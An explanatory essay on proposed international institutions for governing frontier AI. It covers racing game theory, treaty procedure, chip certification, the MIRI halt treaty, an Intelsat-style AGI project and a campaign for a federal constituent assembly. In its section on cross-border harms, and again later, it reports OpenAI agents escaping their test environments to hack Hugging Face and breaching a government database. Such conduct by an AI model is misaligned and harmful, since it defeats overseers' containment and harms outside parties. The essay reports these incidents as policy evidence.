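# Participatory and federal global governance of advanced AI: the proposals and their feasibility

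## What is being proposed, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Proposals for the global governance of advanced AI would have an international body set limits on the most capable AI systems, whichever country builds them. They mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but some address superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. At present, each company decides whether to train a frontier model, within its home government's laws. Under the proposals, the international body might cap the compute (processing power, mostly specialised chips) used for one model, require certain tests before release, or forbid some kinds of system. The designs differ most in how much power the body would have. Some are federal, meaning the body could bind a state that voted against a decision, and some give ordinary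 people a formal role alongside diplomats.

Supporters argue for global governance on the grounds that serious harms from frontier AI would cross borders and that states and companies that fear falling behind will not slow down alone. The first claim is much easier to establish than the second.

### Harms that cross borders

The recent evidence comes from computer security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, and in September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia can regulate AI companies at home, but its rules do not govern how an American firm trains or contains its agents.

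Larger dangers would also cross borders. At the UN Security Council that month, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to acquire. Malware and disease can both spread from one country to another. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat loss of control over a superintelligent system as a public cost, because it would threaten the developer's rival as much as the developer. Most countries can do little to prevent any of this. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that Nighat Dad, formerly of the UN's scientific panel on AI, believes only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow AI development.

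None of that shows that the host governments would not slow AI development, since a catastrophe would harm them too. The claim that they wouldn't slow it depends on the argument about racing.

### Why nobody wants to slow down first

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the argument as a table of numerical payoffs before trying to refute it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) Two states, A and B, each choose to hold back or to race. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

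| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The 4 stands for a lead big enough to dominate the rival, and the 0 for living under a rival with such a lead, but only the order of the numbers matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials facing the prospect of living under a dominant rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

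Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that three of these payoffs do not match the real situation. They cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes accidents and preventive war more likely. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance if a rival can steal the model or sabotage the data centre. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own. With the new payoffs, racing is the better choice only if the rival races. This is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and will keep to it if each believes that the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already reached the same diagnosis in *The Manhattan Trap*, even though they assumed that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, premises that might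 lead a government to race.

The argument depends heavily on raising the payoff for mutual caution from 3 to 5. If it stayed at 3, racing would still never be the worse choice, because a state would get 3 either way against a cautious rival, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against a racing one. But the increase to 5 assumes that the two states can cooperate effectively, which sceptics doubt. The revised table therefore makes a fair case that governments should want an agreement, but is weaker evidence that they can get one.

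### What would change the game

One lever is a shared view of the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reduce it to one inequality. The country that reaches AGI first receives F and the other receives S. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for catastrophe. A country that keeps to the slower pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore lifts a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and this pays when

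$$(0.5 - x)(F - S) > c.$$

With F = 10, S = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The two governments race if both put the danger at c = 1, but if both put it at c = 3, mutual restraint is stable because neither gains by abandoning it. Even at c = 3, a government that expects its rival to accelerate does better to accelerate too (a payoff of 3 against 1), because the danger is there either way. Restraint therefore requires each government to fear the technology and to know that the other fears it.

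Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a state that considers losing control bad enough will pause even if its rival races. They also describe a case in which the leading state pauses out of fear and the trailing state, which is less afraid, takes the opportunity to race. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

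Mutual checks address the fear of cheating. Suppose, in the first table, that a state that races in secret faces a penalty of 2 if inspectors catch it. If they always catch it, its payoff falls from 4 to 2, so it does better with honest restraint, which yields 3. If they catch it half the time, its expected payoff is 3, the same as for restraint. These numbers are only illustrative. Repeated play can also partly deter cheating, since a rival can punish it by racing from then on. But Abraham and colleagues point out that punishment requires detection and that the arrival of AGI ends the game, so the threat is a weaker deterrent the sooner governments expect AGI to arrive.

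Companies face a similar problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government involvement. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. The firms race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk low enough for them to race may be intolerable to everybody else. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

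Side payments reward restraint directly. If each state that holds back receives a benefit worth 2, then in the first table holding back earns 5 against a cautious rival, while racing earns 4. Against a racing rival, both choices earn 2. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to advanced chips as the reward. Only countries with a certified system of frontier regulation could import them. That would be a strong inducement for a country that buys its chips abroad, but a much weaker one for a country that controls the supply.

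### A ladder of arrangements

The levers require institutions with very different powers. A scientific panel, for example, can build a shared understanding of the danger, but it cannot detect violations of an agreement.

| Arrangement | How it works | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Governments meet and exchange evidence | Time, and whatever information it chooses to share |
| Shared standards | States agree on common tests and terms, and apply them at home | Some freedom to define "safe" in its own way |
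| Federated network | National authorities keep their powers and recognise one another's assessments | Its own second look at a model that a foreign authority has cleared |
| Intergovernmental organisation with inspectors | A treaty body, with only the powers its member states grant it, checks data centres and training runs | Secrecy, and the right to be sole judge of its own compliance |
| Federal body with binding powers | The body sets limits on listed matters without needing every member's consent | The last word on those matters |

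Some of these steps require more of governments than others. Up to the federated network, no foreigner has to enter anyone's data centre, and a government that changes its mind can quietly stop cooperating. Once there are international inspectors, foreigners have to be let in, and a government can no longer stop cooperating unnoticed. A federal body is a different kind of commitment, because a government may have to enforce at home a rule it opposed. Belfield proposes most of these steps, but not a federal body. He starts with national rules for large training runs, which government safety institutes would then bring into line with one another. Next, an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, would monitor the result. He expects this to take years or decades.

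By late 2026, states had created forums such as a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Twenty-nine countries had also signed a treaty for a China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). But no body could restrain frontier AI development. In November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

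### Participatory and federal

People who want a stronger body often want it to be both participatory and federal, two ideas that are easily confused. A body is participatory if ordinary people, as well as government delegates, have a formal role in founding or running it. One way to involve them is a citizens' assembly, a group that organisers choose by lot to mirror a population. The assembly hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. A body is federal if it can make binding decisions within listed powers without each member's consent, while its members keep all other powers.

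A body can be federal without being participatory, or the reverse, so an argument for one property does not support the other. A council of ministers from forty governments that could cap training runs by a two-thirds vote would be federal, but the public would have no part in it. If a thousand people drawn by lot from the whole world advised an organisation in which every state could refuse to follow their advice, that would be participatory but not federal. Large attendance does not make a body participatory in this sense. Stokel-Walker reports that more than 1,000 outside organisations came to the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, but inviting organisations is closer to multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part in rule-making alongside governments.

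### Who can block a decision

Suppose five states, A to E, consider a cap on the size of training runs. A, B, C and D favour it, and E either abstains or openly opposes it.

| Decision rule | E abstains | E opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: every member must vote in favour | Fails | Fails |
| Consensus: the decision passes if no member formally objects | Passes | Fails |
| Qualified majority: here, two thirds of the members | Passes, 4 of 5 | Passes, 4 of 5 |
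| The same majority, with a veto for E | Passes | Fails |

A veto lets one named member stop a decision alone. If A held the veto instead of E, the cap would pass in both columns. Unanimity gives all five members a veto and counts an abstention as a refusal. Under consensus, a reluctant government can let a decision through without endorsing it, though diplomats often treat consensus and unanimity as the same thing.

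### How a treaty comes into being

An organisation with inspectors would need a founding treaty, as would a federal body in most designs. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for treaties, including those that create international organisations. Under these rules, a single state can obstruct the process at every stage.

1. Negotiation. Governments send representatives with authority to bargain. E can stay away. If the others think a deal without E is pointless, its absence may end the talks, although no rule gives it that power.
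2. Adoption, when the negotiators settle the text. The default is the consent of every state that took part, so E can stop the treaty here. At an international conference two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority picks another rule. Four of the five could then outvote E. If they opt for consensus, E gets its block back.
3. Signature. E can decline. A state that signs subject to ratification does not yet have to carry out the treaty, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.
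4. Ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound. Many governments need a vote in their legislature first, and E can wait for years or never ratify. It can also ratify with a reservation, a statement that exempts it from particular clauses, unless the treaty forbids this. Where the treaty founds an organisation, the organisation's competent organ normally has to accept the reservation.
5. Entry into force, the point at which the treaty starts to bind those that ratified it. The text usually sets a number of ratifications. If it is silent, all the negotiating states must consent first, and E can hold up the treaty for everyone by doing nothing. Drafters can produce the same result on purpose by requiring the ratification of named states. The Vienna Convention itself dates from May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

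A treaty in force binds its parties, and none of them can use its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. If E stayed out, the treaty does not bind it. If E is also home to a leading AI company, the four that outvoted it on the text have gained little, because E is still free to build advanced AI. A federal body founded by treaty would have to go through the same five stages. By ratifying, each member would agree that the others may outvote it from then on, so a government that expects to lose those votes has good reason not to ratify.

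## What would an international AI institution do?

A government that hosts a leading AI company can stay out of any treaty it dislikes, so an international AI institution has to offer it a reason to join. The main proposals offer access to markets, advanced chips, a veto or a majority of the votes. In one proposal, the institution would judge countries' regulation. In another, it would halt the most advanced research, and in others, governments would build AI together.

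### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would leave oversight of leading companies to their home governments and check how well those governments do it. The scheme works in four steps.

1. The organisation and national regulators write minimum standards.
2. Each state turns the standards into law. In one version, states would license data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, the firms that train large models, and each training run above a threshold such as $10^{24}$ FLOP. (FLOP, floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic steps in a computation.)
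3. The organisation examines the law and the state's capacity to enforce it, then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. States that take part refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips.

A carmaker could therefore lose export markets for using an AI model from an uncertified country to design its brakes. Civil aviation, shipping and finance have comparable regimes. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a "grey" or "black" list.

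Punishing a country that breaks the rules usually means losing some trade with it, so each government would rather leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that restrict trade with uncertified countries. A state that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certification. This works only while the big markets remain in the agreement, and they concede that if one key state left, others could follow, weakening or ending the agreement.

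*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, does not fix a voting rule for the organisation it proposes. It lists votes weighted by something like GDP, permanent board seats for certain states, and consensus, which in practice also favours the powerful. The board might reserve places for the states with the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, with other seats for less advanced states, technical experts and civil society. Because the pressure on states comes from national trade laws, no treaty has to grant the organisation special powers, so it avoids a long process that one reluctant state can hold up. A few major players could start it, and their trade rules would draw in others. Smaller states that cannot afford a regulator of their own could ask the organisation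 to monitor their companies.

Leaving the leading companies to national regulators is meant to protect secrets, since an international inspector might carry a training method home to a rival. But the organisation still has to know how efficient the best algorithms have become in order to choose a sensible FLOP threshold, and a company that has just found a tenfold improvement will not want to tell it. Trager and colleagues also admit that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power, and that borders stop software less easily than goods. The proposal excludes military and intelligence systems.

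The penalty would also be hard to use against a leading AI power. If the organisation refused the United States a certificate, the other members would have to give up American models, and many would probably not comply.

### An inspectorate, a chip agreement and an allied project

Belfield divides the work among several institutions. His International AI Agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI and monitor national regulation. It would grow out of the existing network of government safety institutes, whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and several European countries. The institutes would begin by testing frontier models, and governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits. The agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres only after that.

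A separate Secure Chips Agreement would keep advanced chips from states without certified regulation. Its model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Belfield would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, then add ownership records, random audits and security features on the chips. He thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

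He also proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together at a small number of heavily guarded sites. They would start with a pilot project and then invest more, and the joint effort would eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

That order creates a tension. The agency and the chip agreement depend on China's participation, or at least on China not building a rival supply chain. But China would be accepting inspections and import conditions while the countries behind them pooled their money to build the most capable model in the world. Chinese officials could easily see the package as a way for those countries to stay ahead of China. Belfield argues that a joint project would be less adversarial than one run by a single state. Even if that is true, it may not reassure China, which would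 be left out of the project.

Certification determines who gets chips, so whoever controls certification controls the scheme. If the new agency modeled its board on the IAEA's, the leading AI states would have reserved seats on it.

Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios assume progress in AI will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of compute. He says they would be "much less motivating" if bigger training runs stopped yielding better models, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

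### A halt that two governments control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction, wants to stop the race to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty, which would stay in force, possibly for decades, until researchers can build superintelligence safely. The treaty sorts new training runs by size.

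| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No report, no approval |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, written consent of a US and a Chinese inspector on site |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

Further training of an existing model has a lower cap, $10^{23}$ FLOP. The limits are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Outside a monitored facility, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, these chips perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach $10^{24}$.

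Limits on chips would not be enough, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today would take less than $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, too little to require reporting. The draft therefore also forbids research that would make frontier training more efficient. This is its most intrusive provision, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it.

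A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor permitted training and maintain the list of approved techniques. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would sit above it. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto any decision of the Technical Body. The council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term and could recall them. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

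The effect of a disagreement between the two depends on what they are deciding. If one inspector refuses to approve a training run, the run does not take place, which is the cautious outcome. But if one government refuses to lower the cap, the cap stays where it is, which benefits whoever is making algorithms more efficient. If the research ban fails to slow that progress, a year of deadlock would have roughly the same effect as tripling the cap. The veto is probably necessary anyway, because neither government would let the other decide how much AI it may build.

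All other members would be bound but would have no vote unless the two founders enlarged the council, though the council could invite some of them to debate. Countries that stayed outside would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment and could face sanctions. Members might go further to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow if the United States and China lead.

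They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement did not exist when they wrote. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing some secrets, and handing governments powers they could abuse. Existing chips would remain in use, so a country that withdrew could move quickly. They describe their thresholds as guesses. They propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with measures that build confidence between governments.

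### Intelsat and a joint AGI project

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran a global network of communications satellites. The research group Forethought describes Intelsat's history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but in the early 1960s it chose an international project, largely to win goodwill in its contest with the Soviet Union. European states, Canada, Japan and Australia joined in 1964.

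The founders allocated votes by each member's use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, including those to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, which helped to raise the American share to 60.1 per cent. New members reduced this share, but it could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so some Europeans had to agree. For matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the additional votes required fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so they could then supply the missing votes even if every European government opposed a budget. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

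New agreements replaced these interim rules in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent, and management passed from an American company to Intelsat itself. By then the network had covered every inhabited continent for several years. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat's position, and its members privatised it in 2001.

The philosopher William MacAskill wants to apply the model to AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. In his proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence. Members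 would need the project's permission to train a model above $10^{27}$ FLOP outside it. Voting shares would be based on equity.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23%, with votes for countries only |

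The United States holds 52 per cent of the vote, so it could take ordinary decisions alone, as these need only a simple majority. Major decisions, which include when to release a model, which company builds it and what limits to put on its behaviour, need two thirds, so the United States can block them by itself but cannot pass them alone. If every share counts towards the total, the nine founders together have 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision. If Japan or Germany dissented, the United States would probably need votes from outside the founding group.

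The safeguard weakens if only voting shares count. Before any of the 23 per cent is sold, the United States would hold 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and would meet the two-thirds test alone. The same would happen if companies and individuals bought nearly all of that equity, because their shares carry no votes. MacAskill's main text also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty in his appendix omits this condition. Anyone adopting the treaty would have to restore it or specify how to count the shares.

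MacAskill proposes other safeguards besides votes to restrain the United States, which would house half of the project's computing power. Each founder's leadership could shut down the data centres with a kill switch. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and no one could use it until two thirds of them agreed. These measures are meant to guard against the host government seizing the project once AGI exists.

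Countries outside the project that stayed below the training limit and did not attack members would receive some of the profits, restricted access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other outsiders would lose all AI-related trade. China could join later. MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founding member, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

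MacAskill calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries any real say over AGI. He is also unsure whether an international project would be better than well-regulated private companies, since the project might be slow, incompetent or too powerful. He expects many of his details to be wrong.

The Intelsat precedent shows that the United States once gave up some control over a strategic technology when it could have gone ahead alone, but it is weaker evidence about sharing a military advantage. Forethought notes that armed forces set up separate satellite systems, so Intelsat could leave out defence communications. A project meant to hold a monopoly on AGI could not allow each member's military to build its own AGI.

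### A joint laboratory

Some proposals would have states pool their research in one laboratory, as European governments do for particle physics at CERN. Trager and colleagues distinguish between a laboratory that builds more capable AI, to reduce competitive risk-taking, and one that studies safety, especially questions that profit-seeking companies neglect. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) concerns building AGI, and Scher and colleagues group it with plans for a joint global project that would avoid a race.

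An international laboratory that builds AI would end a race only if its members closed their rival projects or merged them into it. Otherwise, it would be another competitor. It would therefore need a ban on outside work and a way to check that members comply, neither of which CERN has. MacAskill's project includes a ban for this reason. A safety laboratory would be much easier to set up, because it would need neither the ban nor the checks and could share its findings with non-member countries. But it would leave companies free to continue as before.

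At CERN, each member state has one vote and a simple majority settles most questions. If a joint AI laboratory used the same rule, the United States would have no more say than Portugal. That may be tolerable for physics, but it is hard to imagine for a laboratory that would take over the work of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. MacAskill prefers Intelsat as a model. Forethought's history of Intelsat argues that Intelsat deserves consideration because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, though it does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN.

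Scher and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue the goals its makers intend, and that moving the same researchers into an international project would not change that. They would consider a globally monitored project later, as one possible condition for lifting the halt they propose.

### The designs compared

| Design | Function | Membership | Decision rule |
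|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certifies national regulation | Any state that meets the standards, perhaps starting with a few | Left open: weighted votes, permanent seats or consensus |
| Belfield | Monitors regulation, controls chip exports, builds frontier models | Compliant states for the agency and chips, the US and allies for the joint project | Certification determines access to chips |
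| Scher and colleagues | Halts work towards superintelligence | All states in the long run, with the US and China in charge | Both must agree, and each can veto the Technical Body |
| MacAskill | Builds AGI under a near-monopoly | Nine founders, then states and companies that buy equity | Votes by equity: a majority, or two thirds for major decisions, plus six of nine founders in the main text |
| Joint laboratory | Researches capabilities, safety or both | States that fund it | At CERN, one vote per state and usually a simple majority |

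These schemes would treat the same training run very differently. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, according to Belfield. Training it would require a licence under Trager and colleagues' example threshold and would be forbidden under the MIRI draft. MacAskill's project would let anyone train it without permission, because his limit is fifty times that amount.

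Each design's voting rules reflect which states it most needs to recruit. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes the usual trade-off. Weighted votes, which development banks use, make it easier to attract powerful states, but they expose weaker members to exploitation and are associated with lower compliance. Majority votes are quick, but states that expect to be in the minority are reluctant to join. The trade-off is awkward for an AI body because it most needs the consent of the two or three governments that could build the dangerous systems, but it also needs all other states to comply.

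### One central body or several

A single organisation could perform all these functions, or governments could divide them among many. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) looks for design lessons in the history of other international regimes, some of which the proposals also cover.

A single rule matters most where one gap would defeat its purpose. If two bodies set different caps on training runs, companies will take their largest projects to the one with the higher cap. Groups of countries that control exports of missile and chemical technology face the same problem. Trager and colleagues point to their "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one member from going to another. Monitoring is also cheaper for small states when they share one staff.

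If one institution handles every subject, a dispute over one can stop work on the rest. Under the MIRI draft, the same two governments would have to agree on the budget, general policy and the choice of Director-General. A dispute about Taiwan could leave the Technical Body without a head, even if both sides still wanted to limit training. Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, since they expect governments to divide their draft among several agreements. States did this with nuclear weapons, using separate treaties to create the IAEA, restrict the spread of weapons and reduce the American and Soviet arsenals.

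National and international oversight can overlap without causing confusion. Aviation has a global standards body, and the US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses other countries' safety oversight itself. A similar national check for AI would let a government use technical knowledge that it did not want to share. It could also make the international certificate less valuable, as Trager and colleagues warn, because a country that had earned one might still fail an American test.

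Other writers would divide the work further or do without a new institution. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* builds on a framework with five components, including a neutral technical organisation that would track which standards are most widely accepted. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals, includes an approach in which leading countries regulate at home and rely on foreign companies having to meet those rules to sell in their large markets. This can work for products, but a company may create serious danger before it sells anything, as happened when OpenAI's agents escaped their tests and hacked Hugging Face.

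The better arrangement is probably to centralize some functions and divide others among several bodies. Chip tracking and caps on training need one common rule among all the countries that matter. Several bodies can handle safety research, model testing and standards for ordinary products, and may do so better than one. Trager and colleagues similarly propose combining minimum standards for the whole world with stricter ones among allies.

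A central body might also be badly designed, and its members could be stuck with it. Intelsat's founders addressed this by writing temporary rules, and MacAskill does the same. His treaty would expire five years after the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But Intelsat's other members could bargain the American share down to 40 per cent because satellites had not made the United States all-powerful. If AGI gave its controllers the kind of lead MacAskill fears, his project's junior partners might have very little to bargain with when the treaty was renegotiated.

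## What would make it federal?

A fully federal body could outvote even its strongest member. MacAskill's project could outvote Japan or Germany but never the United States, and under MIRI's draft treaty nobody could overrule either of the two founders. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur who runs the Trustless Computing Association, a Geneva non-profit, has campaigned for a fully federal body since March 2023, at first through the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative. In July 2024, in *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, he moved the campaign into a coalition named after the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under an international authority.

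### An assembly that no state could block

Guerreschi blames the weakness of existing treaties on summits that require unanimity. He wants a constituent assembly instead, which is a meeting called to write the founding charter of a new political body. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative sets out most of the process, and *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, by Guerreschi and Savio, adds the rule for ratification.

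1. A few states from different parts of the world, perhaps seven, agree on the assembly's mandate and on how to elect it.
2. They invite all the others. States that join early get temporary economic and voting advantages. The United States and China can join at any time, but the membership of either stays suspended until the other joins.
3. The assembly drafts the charter, with votes weighted mainly by population and GDP. Citizens of the participating states elect 20 per cent of the delegates directly, and a random draw selects another 5 per cent.
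4. The charter becomes binding once 65 per cent of the participating states have ratified it.

The Initiative defends the GDP weighting as a concession to unequal power and to the fact that three billion people cannot read or have no internet access. The assembly's mandate would include bringing literacy and internet access to nearly everyone in the participating states, and GDP's weight would fall to zero as this happened.

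Guerreschi and Savio do not specify whom the charter would bind once 65 per cent of states ratified it. If it followed ordinary treaty law and forty states took part, 26 ratifications would bring it into force, but the other fourteen states would not be bound. The threshold is also a share of states, not of people or chips, so the charter could take effect even if no country that hosts a leading AI company ratified it.

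The new organisation would have three agencies. An AI Safety Agency would set standards and enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, including research into it. A Global Public Benefit AI Lab, a joint venture between states and companies, would try to build AI as capable as anyone's and share the profits and control among its members. An IT Security Agency would certify secure systems for diplomatic communication and for controlling frontier AI. The Initiative put the lab's cost at more than $15 billion, but Guerreschi raised this to several hundred billion in a later funding appeal, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*.

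The Initiative calls this structure federal, but the assembly would write the organisation's voting rules, and an organisation founded by majority vote could still require unanimity for its decisions. If a large state refused to join without a veto, the delegates could vote to grant it one. The result would be an ordinary intergovernmental organisation, apart from the way it was founded.

The laboratory is meant to attract other states before the United States and China join. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, which Guerreschi's campaign published in 2024, argues that early members would gain advanced AI, more independence and more bargaining power in other negotiations. It also accepts that the safety goals cannot be met without the United States and China. Until those two joined, the organisation would be another competitor in the AI race, and its ban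 would not apply to the leading countries.

### What Altman said about a constitutional convention

Guerreschi's campaign cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in support of its method. The Initiative says he proposed the US Constitutional Convention of 1787 as the ideal model for making an AI treaty. In *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications*, Guerreschi wrote that Altman had called for a global constituent assembly.

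The remarks come from Lex Fridman Podcast *#367* (25 March 2023) and concern the narrower subject of how GPT-4 handles offensive requests and who should decide what an AI model may say. Altman describes a "dream scenario" in which everyone on earth deliberates about "where we want to draw the boundary on this system", in something like the Constitutional Convention. OpenAI and other developers would then build the agreed rules into their models. Countries could add their own rules on matters such as free speech, and users could adjust the models further within those limits.

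Altman immediately called the process "impractical as stated" and said he was looking for something close to it. When Fridman asked whether OpenAI could hand the job to others, he said no. He argued that OpenAI is responsible for what it releases and knows more than outsiders about what is coming, so he rejected leaving the rules to the UN and accepting whatever came back. But he said OpenAI should not be the only voice.

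Altman therefore endorsed broad public deliberation about how AI models behave. He did not propose a treaty, a limit on training or an organisation that could overrule OpenAI.

### From seven small states to two large ones

Guerreschi (2024) at first wanted the great powers to join last, saying in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* that the approval of the UN's five veto-holders "should be the end goal and not the starting-point". By then, his campaign had consulted the Geneva missions of four African and South American states with a combined population of 120 million. That September, the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* set a target of three to seven member states by the end of 2024 and at least 15 to 30 by November 2025.

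In January 2025, Guerreschi still opposed leaving the treaty text to Washington and Beijing. He argued in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025) that nobody could judge the two governments' progress until they published a treaty, and that other countries would refuse to obey very strict bans they had not helped to write. But he also wanted to give powerful states more say in the assembly, for the sake of "geopolitical realism".

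By the end of that year, the campaign had shifted from engaging states to persuading the people who influence President Trump, which the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI called a "major strategic pivot". In 2026, Guerreschi wrote that even a perfect treaty among 100 nations "won't matter" unless the United States and China also sign it, and that everything is "in the hands of two men". The coalition's *The ASI Race*, a draft programme for a symposium in Rome, described a treaty process that Washington would lead and the Vatican would back with its moral authority. By the autumn, the coalition was holding private consultations in Washington and said it had working channels to four of the twelve people it most wanted to reach. Its funding page listed ten member NGOs and no member states.

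The change is a concession that small states cannot start the process and expect the great powers to follow. Even an excellent charter written by thirty countries without frontier developers would not stop a training run in California. The change also replaces the public participation that distinguished the original plan, at least for the opening stage, with quiet lobbying of a dozen people around one president.

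The new plan resembles that of Scher and colleagues, in which the United States and China would also lead the coalition. It may well be more realistic, but Guerreschi's second objection from January 2025 still applies. He says that the treaty-making can be designed to prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism, so perhaps the United States and China could bring back the assembly later and convene it themselves. They would then write its mandate, and each would have good reason to include a veto.
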